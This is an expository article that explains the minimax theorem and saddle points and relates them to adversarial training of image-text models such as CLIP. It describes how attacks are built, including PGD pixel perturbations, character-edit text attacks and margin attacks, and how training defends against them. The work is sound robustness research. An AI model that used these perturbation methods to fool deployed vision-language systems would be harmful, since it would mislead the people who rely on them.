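# When the minimax theorem fails: saddle points and convex-concave assumptions in adversarial training of multimodal models

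## What does the minimax theorem promise, and under what conditions?

The minimax theorem is a result in game theory and optimisation about zero-sum games, in which one player's loss is exactly the other's gain. When the theorem applies, a player does as well by committing first, in full view of the opponent, as by replying. In its classical form it also guarantees a saddle point, a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. John von Neumann proved the first version in 1928, and others have since extended it to far more general games.

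In machine learning, the theorem comes up in adversarial training. An attacker can often make a model fail by changing its input slightly, for instance by shifting an image's pixels imperceptibly. Adversarial training fits the model to the worst such change instead of to the clean data. In theory, this is a zero-sum game in which the trainer chooses weights to minimize the loss and the attacker chooses input changes to maximize it. Multimodal models take several types of input at once, such as images, text and audio, which gives an attacker more to tamper with. Researchers often describe this training in terms of saddle points and equilibria, but the theorem justifies that description only if the players' options and the loss meet certain conditions.

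### Who moves first

Von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele*, asked how a player should play to get the best result when every other player is trying to do the same. According to the historian Kjeldsen (2001), in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*, he counted anything from roulette to chess as a game. He made this broad notion tractable by defining a strategy as a complete plan that settles in advance what the player will do in every situation that could arise. Because such a plan already contains every reaction to the opponent, each player can choose one without knowing the other's choice, and even a game of chess reduces to each side picking one number. Von Neumann then replaced the chance events, such as dice rolls and shuffled cards, with their expected payoffs. For two players whose gains add up to zero, this left only a function of two variables.

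We write $f(x,y)$ for that function. The minimiser picks $x$ from a set $X$ to make $f$ small, and the maximiser picks $y$ from a set $Y$ to make $f$ large. A single $x$ or $y$ is a pure strategy.

Suppose the minimiser has to commit first. The maximiser sees $x$ and replies with whatever $y$ hurts most, so the minimiser should pick the $x$ whose worst case is mildest. The result is the min-max value, $\min_x \max_y f(x,y)$. If the maximiser commits first, the same reasoning gives the max-min value, $\max_y \min_x f(x,y)$. (Where no best choice exists, only choices that come ever closer to a limit, mathematicians write inf and sup for min and max. The distinction matters in a few places below.)

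Max-min never exceeds min-max, and the proof takes two lines. For any $x_0$ and $y_0$,

$$\min_x f(x,y_0) \;\le\; f(x_0,y_0) \;\le\; \max_y f(x_0,y).$$

The left end does not depend on $x_0$ and the right end does not depend on $y_0$, so the inequality still holds when we choose $y_0$ to make the left end as large as possible and $x_0$ to make the right end as small as possible. The argument requires no assumptions about $f$, $X$ or $Y$. Optimisers call the result weak duality, and Calder (2025), in *An Elementary Proof of a Minimax Theorem*, explains it by noting that whoever moves second has seen the other's choice and can only benefit from that. The duality gap, which is the min-max value minus the max-min value, measures the advantage of seeing the other's choice first.

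The order of play matters when $f(x,y) = (x-y)^2$, with $x$ and $y$ both between 0 and 1. The minimiser chooses $x$ to be close to $y$, and the maximiser chooses $y$ to be far from $x$. If the minimiser commits first, the maximiser picks the endpoint farther from $x$, and the loss is the larger of $x^2$ and $(1-x)^2$. The minimiser's best choice is $x = 1/2$, which gives a loss of $1/4$. If the maximiser commits first, the minimiser sets $x = y$ and the loss is $0$. So min-max is $1/4$, max-min is $0$, and the gap is $1/4$.

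A saddle point is a pair $(x^*, y^*)$ such that, for every $x$ and $y$,

$$f(x^*,y) \;\le\; f(x^*,y^*) \;\le\; f(x,y^*).$$

At a saddle point $(x^*, y^*)$, the maximiser cannot raise the loss if the minimiser plays $x^*$, and the minimiser cannot lower it if the maximiser plays $y^*$. This is equivalent to a pure Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game. In calculus, a saddle point is instead a point where the gradient vanishes and the surface curves up in one direction and down in another. In the lecture notes *Minimax*, Yu (2022) warns students not to confuse the two meanings.

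A saddle point exists exactly when some $x$ attains the min-max value, some $y$ attains the max-min value, and the two values are equal. If $(x^*,y^*)$ is a saddle point, the min-max value is at most $\max_y f(x^*,y) = f(x^*,y^*) = \min_x f(x,y^*)$, which is at most the max-min value. Weak duality gives the opposite inequality, so all of these values are equal. Conversely, if $x^*$ attains the min-max value and $y^*$ attains the max-min value, then $f(x^*,y^*)$ lies between the two values. If they are equal, $f(x^*,y^*)$ equals both, which gives both saddle inequalities.

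Both halves of that condition are needed. Zhang, Poupart and Yu (2022), in *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games*, give the function $f(x,y) = x^4/4 - x^2/2 + xy$, with $x$ and $y$ any real numbers. A minimiser who moves first must choose $x = 0$, since for any other $x$ the maximiser can send $xy$ to infinity; the loss is $0$. A maximiser who moves first does best with $y = 0$, and the minimiser answers with $x = 1$ or $x = -1$ for a loss of $-1/4$. Both players have a best first move, but the values differ, so there is no saddle point. Because of games like this, Zhang and colleagues turn to weaker, local notions of a solution. The values can also agree while a best move is missing, as Yu points out. An example is $f(x,y) = y e^{-x}$, with $x$ any real number and $y$ between 0 and 1. Both values are $0$, but the minimiser's worst-case loss, $e^{-x}$, is positive for every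 $x$, so again there is no saddle point.

A saddle point $(x^*, y^*)$ is useful in practice because each half certifies that the other is optimal. Choosing $x^*$ caps the loss whatever the maximiser does, and no other $x$ has a lower cap because every $x$ has at least that loss against $y^*$. The players also do not need to coordinate, since Yu shows that combining the minimiser's half of one saddle point with the maximiser's half of another gives a saddle point with the same loss.

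### What the conditions do

Many small games have no saddle point in pure strategies. In matching pennies, each player shows one side of a coin, and the maximiser wins 1 if the sides match and loses 1 if they differ. Whoever shows first loses, so min-max is $1$ and max-min is $-1$. Von Neumann let players randomise by using mixed strategies, which are probability distributions over their pure strategies. If the minimiser plays row $i$ of a payoff matrix $A$ with probability $p_i$ and the maximiser plays column $j$ with probability $q_j$, the minimiser's expected loss is $p^\top A q$. Von Neumann proved that this expected loss has a saddle point for every finite matrix. In matching pennies, the saddle point is for both players to toss their coins fairly, and the value is $0$.

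The payoff $p^\top A q$ is bilinear, meaning linear in $p$ for fixed $q$ and linear in $q$ for fixed $p$. The probability vectors form a simplex, such as a segment, triangle or tetrahedron. Much of the later work identified which properties of simplices and bilinear functions the theorem depends on.

Convexity is the main one. A set is convex if it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. A function is convex if its graph never rises above the chord between two of its points, and concave if its graph never falls below the chord. A payoff is convex-concave if it is convex in $x$ for each fixed $y$ and concave in $y$ for each fixed $x$. Calder proves that a continuous convex-concave payoff has a saddle point whenever $X$ and $Y$ are convex, compact (closed and bounded, in finite dimensions) and have non-empty interiors. The proof is short enough to follow in full. For a candidate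 pair $(x,y)$, define

$$\Phi(x,y) = \int_Y\!\int_X \big(f(x,v) - f(u,y)\big)_+^2 \, du\, dv,$$

where the subscript plus replaces negative numbers by zero. The bracket compares the loss after the maximiser switches to $v$ with the loss after the minimiser switches to $u$. At a saddle point it is never positive, and $\Phi = 0$ holds only at saddle points. So it is enough to show that the smallest value of $\Phi$ is zero.

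Continuity and compactness guarantee that some pair $(x^*,y^*)$ makes $\Phi$ smallest. Now step a small fraction $t$ of the way from there towards any other pair $(x,y)$. Because $X$ and $Y$ are convex, the step stays inside them, so $\Phi$ cannot drop. Because $f$ is convex-concave, the bracket after the step is at most $(1-t)\,g(u,v) + t\,h(u,v;x,y)$, with $g(u,v) = f(x^*,v) - f(u,y^*)$ and $h(u,v;x,y) = f(x,v) - f(u,y)$. Letting $t$ shrink to zero gives

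$$\Phi(x^*,y^*) \;\le\; \int_Y\!\int_X g(u,v)_+ \, h(u,v;x,y)\, du\, dv.$$

We multiply both sides by $g(x,y)_+$ and integrate over $x$ and $y$ as well. Swapping $(u,v)$ with $(x,y)$ flips the sign of $h$ and leaves the rest of the integrand unchanged, so the right side integrates to zero. Hence $\Phi(x^*,y^*)$ is zero, and $(x^*,y^*)$ is a saddle point.

Sion (1958), in *On General Minimax Theorems*, got by with much less. By then one group of authors had theorems for convex-concave payoffs with mild continuity requirements, and Hukukane Nikaidô had one with a weaker curvature condition but stronger continuity. Sion's theorem combined the weak curvature with the weak continuity. Its conditions are these:

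- $X$ and $Y$ are convex, and at least one of them is compact.
- $f$ is quasiconvex in $x$: for every level $c$, the choices $x$ with $f(x,y) \le c$ form a convex set. It is quasiconcave in $y$: the choices $y$ with $f(x,y) \ge c$ form a convex set.
- $f$ is lower semicontinuous in $x$, so at a limit point it may jump down but not up, and upper semicontinuous in $y$, so there it may jump up but not down.

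When the minimax theorem's conditions hold, min-max equals max-min. If both players' strategy sets are compact, each player also has an optimal strategy when moving first, so a saddle point exists.

Quasiconvexity is weaker than convexity: the function $\sqrt{|x|}$ is quasiconvex but far from convex. However, as Yu notes, a sum of quasiconvex functions need not be quasiconvex. For example, $\sqrt{|x|} + \sqrt{|x-1|}$ equals 1 at $x = 0$ and at $x = 1$ but rises to about 1.41 between them. Losses in machine learning are sums over training examples, so quasiconvexity on each example would not be enough to guarantee that the total loss is quasiconvex.

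Sion's proof relies on a topological covering theorem. Komiya's *Elementary Proof for Sion's Minimax Theorem* (1988) needs only compactness and the fact that a line segment is connected, and it makes it easy to see where each hypothesis is used. Let $X$ be the compact set, and take any number $\alpha$ below the min-max value. We want to find a single $y_0$ that keeps the loss above $\alpha$ for every $x$. If one exists for every such $\alpha$, max-min is at least min-max.

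Every $x$ meets some $y$ that pushes the loss above $\alpha$. For each $y$, the choices $x$ that escape it form a closed set, by lower semicontinuity. No $x$ escapes every $y$, so by compactness finitely many $y$'s already leave no $x$ unscathed. Komiya then merges these, two at a time, into one. Suppose $y_1$ and $y_2$ together catch every $x$, but no single point on the segment between them does. Take any $z$ on that segment. By quasiconcavity, an $x$ that escapes $z$ must escape $y_1$ or $y_2$, and it cannot escape both. By quasiconvexity, the choices that escape $z$ form one connected piece, so all of them escape $y_1$ or all of them escape $y_2$. As $z$ slides from one end of the segment to the other, it has to change from one camp to the other. Upper semicontinuity makes both camps closed, and nobody can cut a segment into two disjoint, non-empty, closed parts. So some $z$ does the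 job alone. (Komiya leaves a little slack between two loss levels to make these steps exact.)

Dropping a hypothesis can cost the whole result. In each game below the minimiser picks $x$ and the maximiser picks $y$.

| Condition that fails | Game | Max-min | Min-max |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Y$ is convex | $xy$, with $x$ from $-1$ to $1$ and $y$ either $-1$ or $1$ | $-1$ | $0$ |
| $f$ is quasiconcave in $y$ | $(x-y)^2$, with both from 0 to 1 | $0$ | $1/4$ |
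| One set is compact | $y - x$, with both from 0 upwards | $-\infty$ | $+\infty$ |
| $f$ is upper semicontinuous in $y$ | Both from 0 to 1; loss 0 if $x=0$ and $y<1/2$, or if $x=1$ and $y\ge 1/2$; otherwise loss 1 | $0$ | $1$ |

The game with $y$ restricted to two values is Calder's, with the roles exchanged, and the one with the jump at $1/2$ is Sion's. Sion built his to show that the theorem needs semicontinuity, even in one dimension. He added that continuity plays only a secondary role for fully convex-concave payoffs. He also recovered a theorem of Hellmuth Kneser and Ky Fan that requires only one set to be compact and semicontinuity only in that set's variable.

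These conditions are sufficient, but none is necessary for a particular game. Let $f(x,y) = a(x) + b(y)$, where $a$ has a minimum and $b$ has a maximum. The points where they reach these values form a saddle point, however irregular the two functions are, because neither player's best choice depends on the other's. A payoff that fails Sion's conditions may therefore still have a saddle point, but the theorem doesn't guarantee one, so someone has to find it or prove that none exists.

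### Why randomising brings convexity back

The game $(x-y)^2$ is convex in $x$, as the theorem requires, but it is also convex in $y$, where the theorem requires concavity. At $x = 1/2$, the maximiser's payoff is highest at the two ends of the interval and lower everywhere in between, so the set of good choices splits into two pieces.

Now let the maximiser move first but toss a fair coin, playing $y = 0$ on heads and $y = 1$ on tails. The minimiser knows the odds but not the outcome. The expected loss is

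$$\tfrac12 x^2 + \tfrac12 (1-x)^2 = \left(x - \tfrac12\right)^2 + \tfrac14.$$

The best reply to the coin is $x = 1/2$, which gives a loss of $1/4$. Randomising therefore raises the max-min value from $0$ to $1/4$, which equals the min-max value. The coin and $x = 1/2$ form a saddle point of the enlarged game, because no other $x$ gives a lower loss against the coin and no $y$ gives a higher loss against $x = 1/2$.

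No other distribution guarantees the maximiser a higher expected loss. If $y$ is random, the minimiser's best reply is the mean of $y$, and the expected loss is then the variance of $y$. A random number between 0 and 1 has variance at most $1/4$, and it reaches $1/4$ only when it is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

The minimiser does not need to randomise. Because the loss is convex in $x$, replacing a random $x$ by its average cannot raise the expected loss against any $y$. More generally, a player with a convex set of choices can use a pure strategy if the payoff is convex in their choice when they are minimising, or concave when they are maximising. A player may need to randomise only when these conditions fail.

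The trick works for any payoff because of how averages behave. If the minimiser draws $x$ from a distribution $\mu$ and the maximiser draws $y$ from $\nu$, the expected loss is

$$E(\mu,\nu) = \iint f(x,y)\, d\mu(x)\, d\nu(y).$$

Suppose the minimiser plays $\mu_1$ with probability $t$ and $\mu_2$ otherwise. The expected loss is then $t\,E(\mu_1,\nu) + (1-t)\,E(\mu_2,\nu)$, so $E$ is linear in $\mu$. By the same argument it is linear in $\nu$, whatever the shape of $f$. A linear function is both convex and concave. The sets of distributions are also convex, because a mixture of two probability distributions is itself a probability distribution. In Calder's game the maximiser could choose only $-1$ or $1$, which is not a convex set. The set of distributions over those two choices is convex, and the value becomes $0$.

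Glicksberg (1952), in *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem*, proved that a game has a saddle point in mixed strategies if both sets of pure strategies are compact and the payoff is continuous. Given the opponent's distribution, a player always has a best reply, because a continuous function on a compact set reaches its maximum. The set of best replies is convex, because a mixture of two best replies is also a best reply. Shizuo Kakutani had shown in 1941 that if a map with a closed graph sends each point of a compact convex set to a non-empty convex subset, some point belongs to its own image. Glicksberg extended this from finite dimensions to infinite-dimensional spaces, including spaces of distributions over a continuum. His proof applies the result to the map from each pair of distributions to the best replies against them. A fixed point of this map is a pair in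 which each distribution is a best reply to the other, and so a saddle point.

With mixed strategies, the players choose from a space of distributions vastly larger than the original strategy space. The guarantee covers the average loss over the draw, so any single draw may do worse. The mixed value always lies between the pure max-min and min-max values, so randomising can only help whoever moves first. How much of this carries over when one player is a neural network depends on which distributions anyone can train and deploy.

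### A game with no value even in mixed strategies

Glicksberg's theorem assumes a continuous payoff as well as compact sets of pure strategies. Five years later Sion and Philip Wolfe published a game with compact strategy sets but a discontinuous payoff, and it has no value. One player picks $x$ and the other picks $y$, both from 0 to 1. The loss is $-1$ when $y < x < y + 1/2$, $0$ when $x = y$ or $x = y + 1/2$, and $1$ otherwise.

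*Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game* (Aspect and Ewerhart, 2026) restates the game's solution. A maximiser who has to announce a distribution first can guarantee an expected payoff of $1/3$ and no more, for instance by playing 0, $1/2$ and 1 with equal probability. Against an $x$ strictly between 0 and $1/2$, the choice $y = 0$ loses and the other two win, which averages to $1/3$, and no other $x$ brings the average lower. A minimiser who has to announce first can hold the expected loss to $3/7$ and no lower, by playing $1/4$ with probability $1/7$, $1/2$ with probability $2/7$ and 1 with probability $4/7$. This leaves a gap of $2/21$, a little under $0.1$, even though both players can randomise.

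Aspect and Ewerhart describe the game as a contest to bid closest to $1/2$ while staying below it. No number below $1/2$ is closest to it, so whoever moves second can always bid between the first player's bid and $1/2$. As bids approach $1/2$ from below, their payoffs do not converge to the payoff at $1/2$. The expected loss is therefore not continuous in the players' distributions, and the best-reply argument in Glicksberg's proof fails.

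A small change to the offset of one half is enough to give the game a value. Aspect and Ewerhart replaced the offset with a number $\alpha$. The game has the value $1/3$ for every $\alpha$ between $1/2$ and 1, and the value $1/2$ for every $\alpha$ between $1/3$ and $1/2$. The payoff jumps just as sharply in those versions, so continuity, like convexity, is sufficient but not necessary for a game to have a value.

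A computer stores only finitely many numbers, and von Neumann's theorem gives every finite game a value in mixed strategies, but that value can depend on how the original game is made finite. Aspect and Ewerhart showed this by restricting both players to an evenly spaced grid. With an even number of steps, the grid game has the value $2/5$, however fine the grid. With an odd number, the value is $3/7$ if the payoff is left unchanged. But an odd grid has no two points exactly one half apart, so one of the payoff's borderlines disappears. Restoring it changes the value to $1/3$, $2/5$ or $1/2$, depending on how it is restored. The value $1/2$ lies outside the interval between the original game's two values.

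## What game does adversarial training of a multimodal model set up?

An adversarial example is an input altered to fool a model. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defence against such inputs as a min-max problem, and many later methods start from their version. The trainer picks the network's weights $\theta$, and for each example, say an image $x$ with label $y$, the attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ from a fixed set $S$:

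$$\min_\theta \varphi(\theta), \qquad \varphi(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

We call $\varphi(\theta)$ the worst-case loss, and the search for the worst $\delta$ at fixed weights the inner maximisation. The loss $L$ is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right label.

The set $S$ contains the perturbations the defence is meant to cover. Mądry and colleagues let every pixel change by at most $\varepsilon$, the attacker's budget, so $S$ is a ball in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$. With a budget of 4/255, a pixel with brightness 100 on the usual 0 to 255 scale can take any value from 96 to 104. If the worst-case loss is close to zero, almost no example has a perturbation in $S$ that fools the network, but this doesn't tell us about perturbations outside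 $S$.

### One training step

For a neural network, nobody has a formula for the worst perturbation. Trainers approximate it with projected gradient descent, or PGD, and one step of adversarial training then runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of examples and hold the weights fixed.
2. Start each perturbation at zero or at a random point in $S$.
3. Compute how the loss changes with each pixel, and move every pixel by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
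4. Move any pixel that has left its allowed range back to the edge of that range.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a set number of times.
6. Hold the perturbed images fixed, compute how the loss changes with the weights, and move the weights in the direction that lowers it.

Steps 3 and 4 together are

$$x^{s+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^s + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x^s,y)\big),$$

where $\Pi$ is the return to the allowed set. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$.

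PGD takes a lot of computation because each step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, put the extra computation at 5 to 10 times that of ordinary training. To train a large model from scratch, they started with small images and two PGD steps and worked up to larger images and four steps.

Step 6 treats the perturbation as a constant, although changing the weights would also change the worst perturbation. Danskin's theorem, discussed later, gives conditions under which this is harmless.

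### Many small attacks, one opponent

In this formula the attacker solves a separate problem for every example, whereas the minimax theorem is about one opponent who makes one choice. The two descriptions agree. With $n$ training examples,

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \max_{\delta_i\in S} L(\theta,x_i+\delta_i,y_i) \;=\; \max_{(\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n)\in S^n}\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L(\theta,x_i+\delta_i,y_i).$$

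The right side cannot exceed the left, since no term can exceed its own maximum. The two sides are equal when every $\delta_i$ is the worst perturbation for its own example. We can choose them this way because each $\delta_i$ appears in only one term, and choosing one does not restrict the others.

For a whole distribution of examples, the list of perturbations becomes a function $a$ that assigns a perturbation $a(x,y)$ in $S$ to each example, and

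$$\varphi(\theta) = \max_a f(\theta,a), \qquad f(\theta,a) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta,x+a(x,y),y)\big].$$

(The function has to be regular enough for the average to be defined. A continuous loss and a compact $S$ ensure that a suitable one exists.) The game now has two players and one payoff, $f$. The attacker's $a$ is a strategy in von Neumann's sense. ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has 1.28 million training images, so at 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, a plan for all of them takes about 190 billion numbers. Trainers never write down the whole plan. PGD recomputes the entries for the current batch against the current weights, then discards them.

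### Models that match images with text

Most of this work centres on CLIP, a model that Radford, Kim and colleagues trained at OpenAI on 400 million images with their captions and described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a vector, called an embedding, in a shared space. Cosine similarity measures how well an image and a text match. It is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, so it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

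Training pulls matching pairs together and pushes the rest apart. Take a batch of $N$ pairs and let $s_{ij}$ be the similarity of image $i$ and text $j$. The contrastive loss is the average of two halves,

$$L_{I} = -\frac1N\sum_i \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}, \qquad L_{T} = -\frac1N\sum_i \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}.$$

The first half of the loss is the cross-entropy for picking the right caption for each image out of the $N$ in the batch. The second is the cross-entropy for picking the right image for each caption. The learned temperature $\tau$ sets how much a small difference in similarity counts. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs. The trained model can do zero-shot classification, which means sorting images into categories it never trained on. The user writes a text such as "a photo of a dog" for each category, and the model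 picks the category whose text is most similar to the image.

The identity above does not carry over to the second half of the loss, $L_T$. In $L_I$, perturbing image $i$ affects only the term for image $i$. In $L_T$, image $i$ is also a wrong answer for every other caption, so the best perturbation for one image depends on what the attacker does to the others. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) therefore optimises all the perturbations in a batch together. There are still two players, but the attacker's plan now assigns perturbations to whole batches, and the same image may get different perturbations in different batches.

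Many larger systems reuse CLIP's image encoder. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, which describe images and answer questions about them, feed its output through connecting layers into a language model. Their loss sums the negative log-probability that the model assigns to each token (roughly, a word) of the correct answer, given the tokens before it. An attack on the image can affect the answer only by changing the encoder's output.

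### What the attacker may change

With two modalities, the attacker can alter the image, the text or both:

$$\min_\theta \;\mathbb{E}_{(x,t,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon,\;\, t'\in T_k(t)} L(\theta;\,x+\delta,\,t',\,y)\Big].$$

Here $T_k(t)$ is the set of texts within $k$ edits of $t$, and $y$ is the right answer, which for pure matching is which image belongs to which text. The image perturbations form a continuous, convex set, but the text edits form a finite, discrete set.

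The list is finite but long. A 30-character caption in an alphabet of 100 symbols has about 6,000 neighbours one character away, and more than ten million within two. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, sample from this list when they train a text encoder. Their attack tries a space at each of 50 random positions and keeps the position that raises the loss most. It then tries 50 random characters there and keeps the one that raises the loss most.

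It is also harder to say which edits should count. A few grey levels of pixel noise don't change what an image shows, but one new word can make a caption false, and then the model should change its answer. Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite a test in which 56.5% of one method's word-level attacks changed the meaning of the sentence. They use character edits instead and, in training, rule out any that create a new English word.

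Most researchers give each modality its own budget. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Stage Globally-Diverse Adversarial Attack for Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, allow 8/255 per pixel and one replaced token, and the attacker can use both in full. A shared budget would make the attacker choose. One way to write it is

$$\frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon} + \frac{d(t,t')}{k} \le 1,$$

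where $d$ counts the edits. With $k=2$, one edit leaves half the image budget, and two edits leave none. The worst image perturbation then depends on how much of the budget went on text, even for a loss in which the two attacks do not interact.

In principle, the order in which the attacker handles the two modalities does not matter, because both choices aim to maximize the same loss and a maximum over two variables can be taken in either order. In practice the order does matter, because attacks search imperfectly. Chen and colleagues examined a well-known attack that edits the text, then the image, then the text again, and found that the second text edit usually made the attack less successful.

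### Three losses to train against

The first method for making CLIP robust was TeCoA, by Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*. It attacks the match between image and text. Write $\phi$ for the image encoder, $\psi$ for the text encoder and $t_k$ for the text "a photo of" class $k$. TeCoA fine-tunes $\phi$ by solving

$$\min_\phi \sum_i \max_{\|z-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} -\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t_{y_i}))}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t_k))}}.$$

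This is the Mądry problem with CLIP as the classifier. The texts stay as they are, and only the image encoder changes.

*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) identifies two faults in this training method. The training uses only ImageNet class names, so the encoder may distort the embeddings of images that show anything else. Also, cosine similarity ignores the length of an embedding, so fine-tuning can stretch or shrink embeddings without affecting the loss. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo depend on that length, so they can fail even on clean images when it changes.

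Their alternative, FARE, drops the text altogether. It asks the new encoder to map every attacked image close to where the original encoder $\phi_{\rm org}$ put the clean one:

$$\min_\phi \sum_i \max_{\|z-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \big\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\rm org}(x_i)\big\|_2^2.$$

If this loss gets near zero, the new encoder also agrees with the old one on clean images, so it can replace the old one inside a larger system without retraining the rest. Abad Rocamora and colleagues applied the same objective to the text encoder. Other methods mix the two ideas, such as PMG-AFT, which *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes as combining a classification loss under attack with a term for matching the original model's predictions.

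The third approach attacks the whole system. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) perturb the image to raise the language model's loss on the correct answer, then train the connecting layers and the language model on the perturbed images. Wang and colleagues first train CLIP from scratch on a contrastive loss under attack, then do much the same as Malik and colleagues in a second stage. Malik and colleagues argue that methods like FARE sacrifice robustness to make the encoder an easy replacement for CLIP's, because it has to stay close to CLIP's original embeddings.

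None of these perturbs images and text in the same example. Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*, come closer by stating a joint problem with an attacked image and an attacked text. But the loss they minimise is a weighted sum of two contrastive terms, one matching attacked images with clean texts and the other matching clean images with attacked texts. They reject matching attacked images with attacked texts because they think it gives the model no useful guidance. At test time they attack both modalities at once, so the test includes combinations that the training loss did not.

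### The attacker moves last

All these problems have the minimum on the outside, which matches how attacks usually happen. The trainer releases the model, and the attacker then studies it to find the perturbation that increases its loss the most. In white-box tests, the strictest kind, the attacker has the model's weights, which is realistic for any system built on CLIP's public encoder. Security therefore depends on the min-max value, or more precisely on the worst-case loss of the model the trainer releases.

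The max-min value belongs to a different situation, in which the attacker publishes a plan $a$ and the trainer then fits a model to it. Some defences come close to this. In AdvPT, as Zhou and colleagues describe it, the adversarial images are ready before training begins. For any fixed plan $a$,

$$\min_\theta f(\theta,a) \;\le\; \max_{a'}\min_\theta f(\theta,a') \;\le\; \min_\theta\varphi(\theta).$$

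The lowest loss a trainer can reach on ready-made attacks is thus a lower limit on the min-max value. It does not limit how badly the trained model will do against someone who attacks it afterwards. Recomputing the attack at every training step keeps the order of moves closer to the real one, in which the attacker moves last.

Mądry and colleagues call their formula a "saddle point problem", but it contains no saddle point. Their guarantee needs only weights with a small worst-case loss. A saddle point would also include a single attack plan $a^*$ that can be used to prove those weights are optimal. Weights can still be optimal without a saddle point, but then no single attack plan can be used to prove it.

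### Is the game zero-sum?

The formula defines a zero-sum game, since the trainer minimizes the same $L$ that the attacker maximizes. But users care whether the model gets the answer right, and cross-entropy is only a proxy for that. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) argues that this proxy works for the trainer but not for the attacker.

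Cross-entropy is an upper bound on error. If the model picks a wrong label, the right one has a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Training that lowers the loss therefore pushes the error down too. But an attacker who raises the loss may not cause an error, because the loss can be high even when the answer is right. Robey and colleagues give an example, adapted here to ten classes. One perturbation gives the right class a probability of 0.11, one wrong class 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each, so the answer is right but the loss is 2.21. Another gives the right class 0.49 and one wrong class 0.51, so the answer is wrong but the loss is only 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks the first and misses the adversarial example.

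Their remedy has the attacker maximize a different quantity, the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right class. This margin is positive exactly when the model errs. The attacker runs one search per wrong class and keeps the input with the largest margin. The trainer then lowers the cross-entropy on that input. The two players now have different payoffs, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

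The loss divided by $\ln 2$ is at least the error for every perturbation, so its largest value is at least the largest error. Minimising the worst-case cross-entropy therefore minimises an upper bound on the worst-case error, provided that the inner maximisation is exact. This makes it too strong to say, as Robey and colleagues do, that the usual substitution "voids all guarantees on the robustness of trained classifiers". The example does show that the bound can be loose, and that the trainer may spend effort on inputs that the model already gets right. The cross-entropy at the input with the largest margin is a tighter bound on the same error.

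The experiments show a modest difference. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images, a network trained with PGD classified 46.7% of images correctly under a ten-step PGD attack and 43.6% under a ten-step margin attack, so PGD overstated its robustness by about three points. Training against the margin attack did not improve peak accuracy under APGD, a refinement of PGD, where both kinds of network reached about 44%. It did help in long training runs. By the end of these, the PGD-trained network had fallen to 42.6%, while the margin-trained network stayed at 44.1%.

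For multimodal models the mismatch can be wider, because the trainer may not know what the encoder will be used for. Suppose an attacker can shift an embedding either by 3 units in a direction that doesn't affect the language model's answer or by 1 unit in a direction that flips it. FARE's inner maximisation picks the first shift because it is longer, so training reduces that shift and doesn't target the harmful one until the first is the shorter of the two.

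Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025), in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, measured something close to this on 10,000 ImageNet images. They attacked the images in three ways and recorded the attacked images' average cosine similarity to the clean image, the class label and a detailed caption.

| Attack | Clean image | Class label | Caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.285 | 0.313 |
| On the label match, as in TeCoA | 0.597 | 0.120 | 0.203 |
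| On the distance from the clean image, as in FARE | 0.271 | 0.170 | 0.157 |
| On the caption match | 0.576 | 0.199 | 0.100 |

Each attack did the most damage to its own target. The FARE attack moved the embeddings much further from the clean images than the label attack did, yet left them closer to the right label. These measurements are average similarities, not error counts, but they show that the worst perturbation for one loss is not the worst for another.

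Schlarmann and colleagues partly answer this for FARE by proving that if two embeddings of an image are a distance $r$ apart, their cosine similarities to any text differ by at most $2r/\|\phi_{\rm org}(x)\|$. The inequality holds for any two vectors, so it still applies when one is the embedding of an attacked image. Let $r$ be the largest distance that any allowed attack can create between the new embedding and the original one. If, under the original encoder, the image's similarity to the right label exceeds its similarity to every other label by more than $4r/\|\phi_{\rm org}(x)\|$, no allowed attack can change the choice, whatever loss the attacker uses. This guarantee requires the true maximum, and PGD finds only a lower bound on it. The guarantee also covers only classification by similarity. A language model's output may change sharply along some directions in the embedding and hardly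 at all along others, so a small $r$ does not by itself limit what the model will write.

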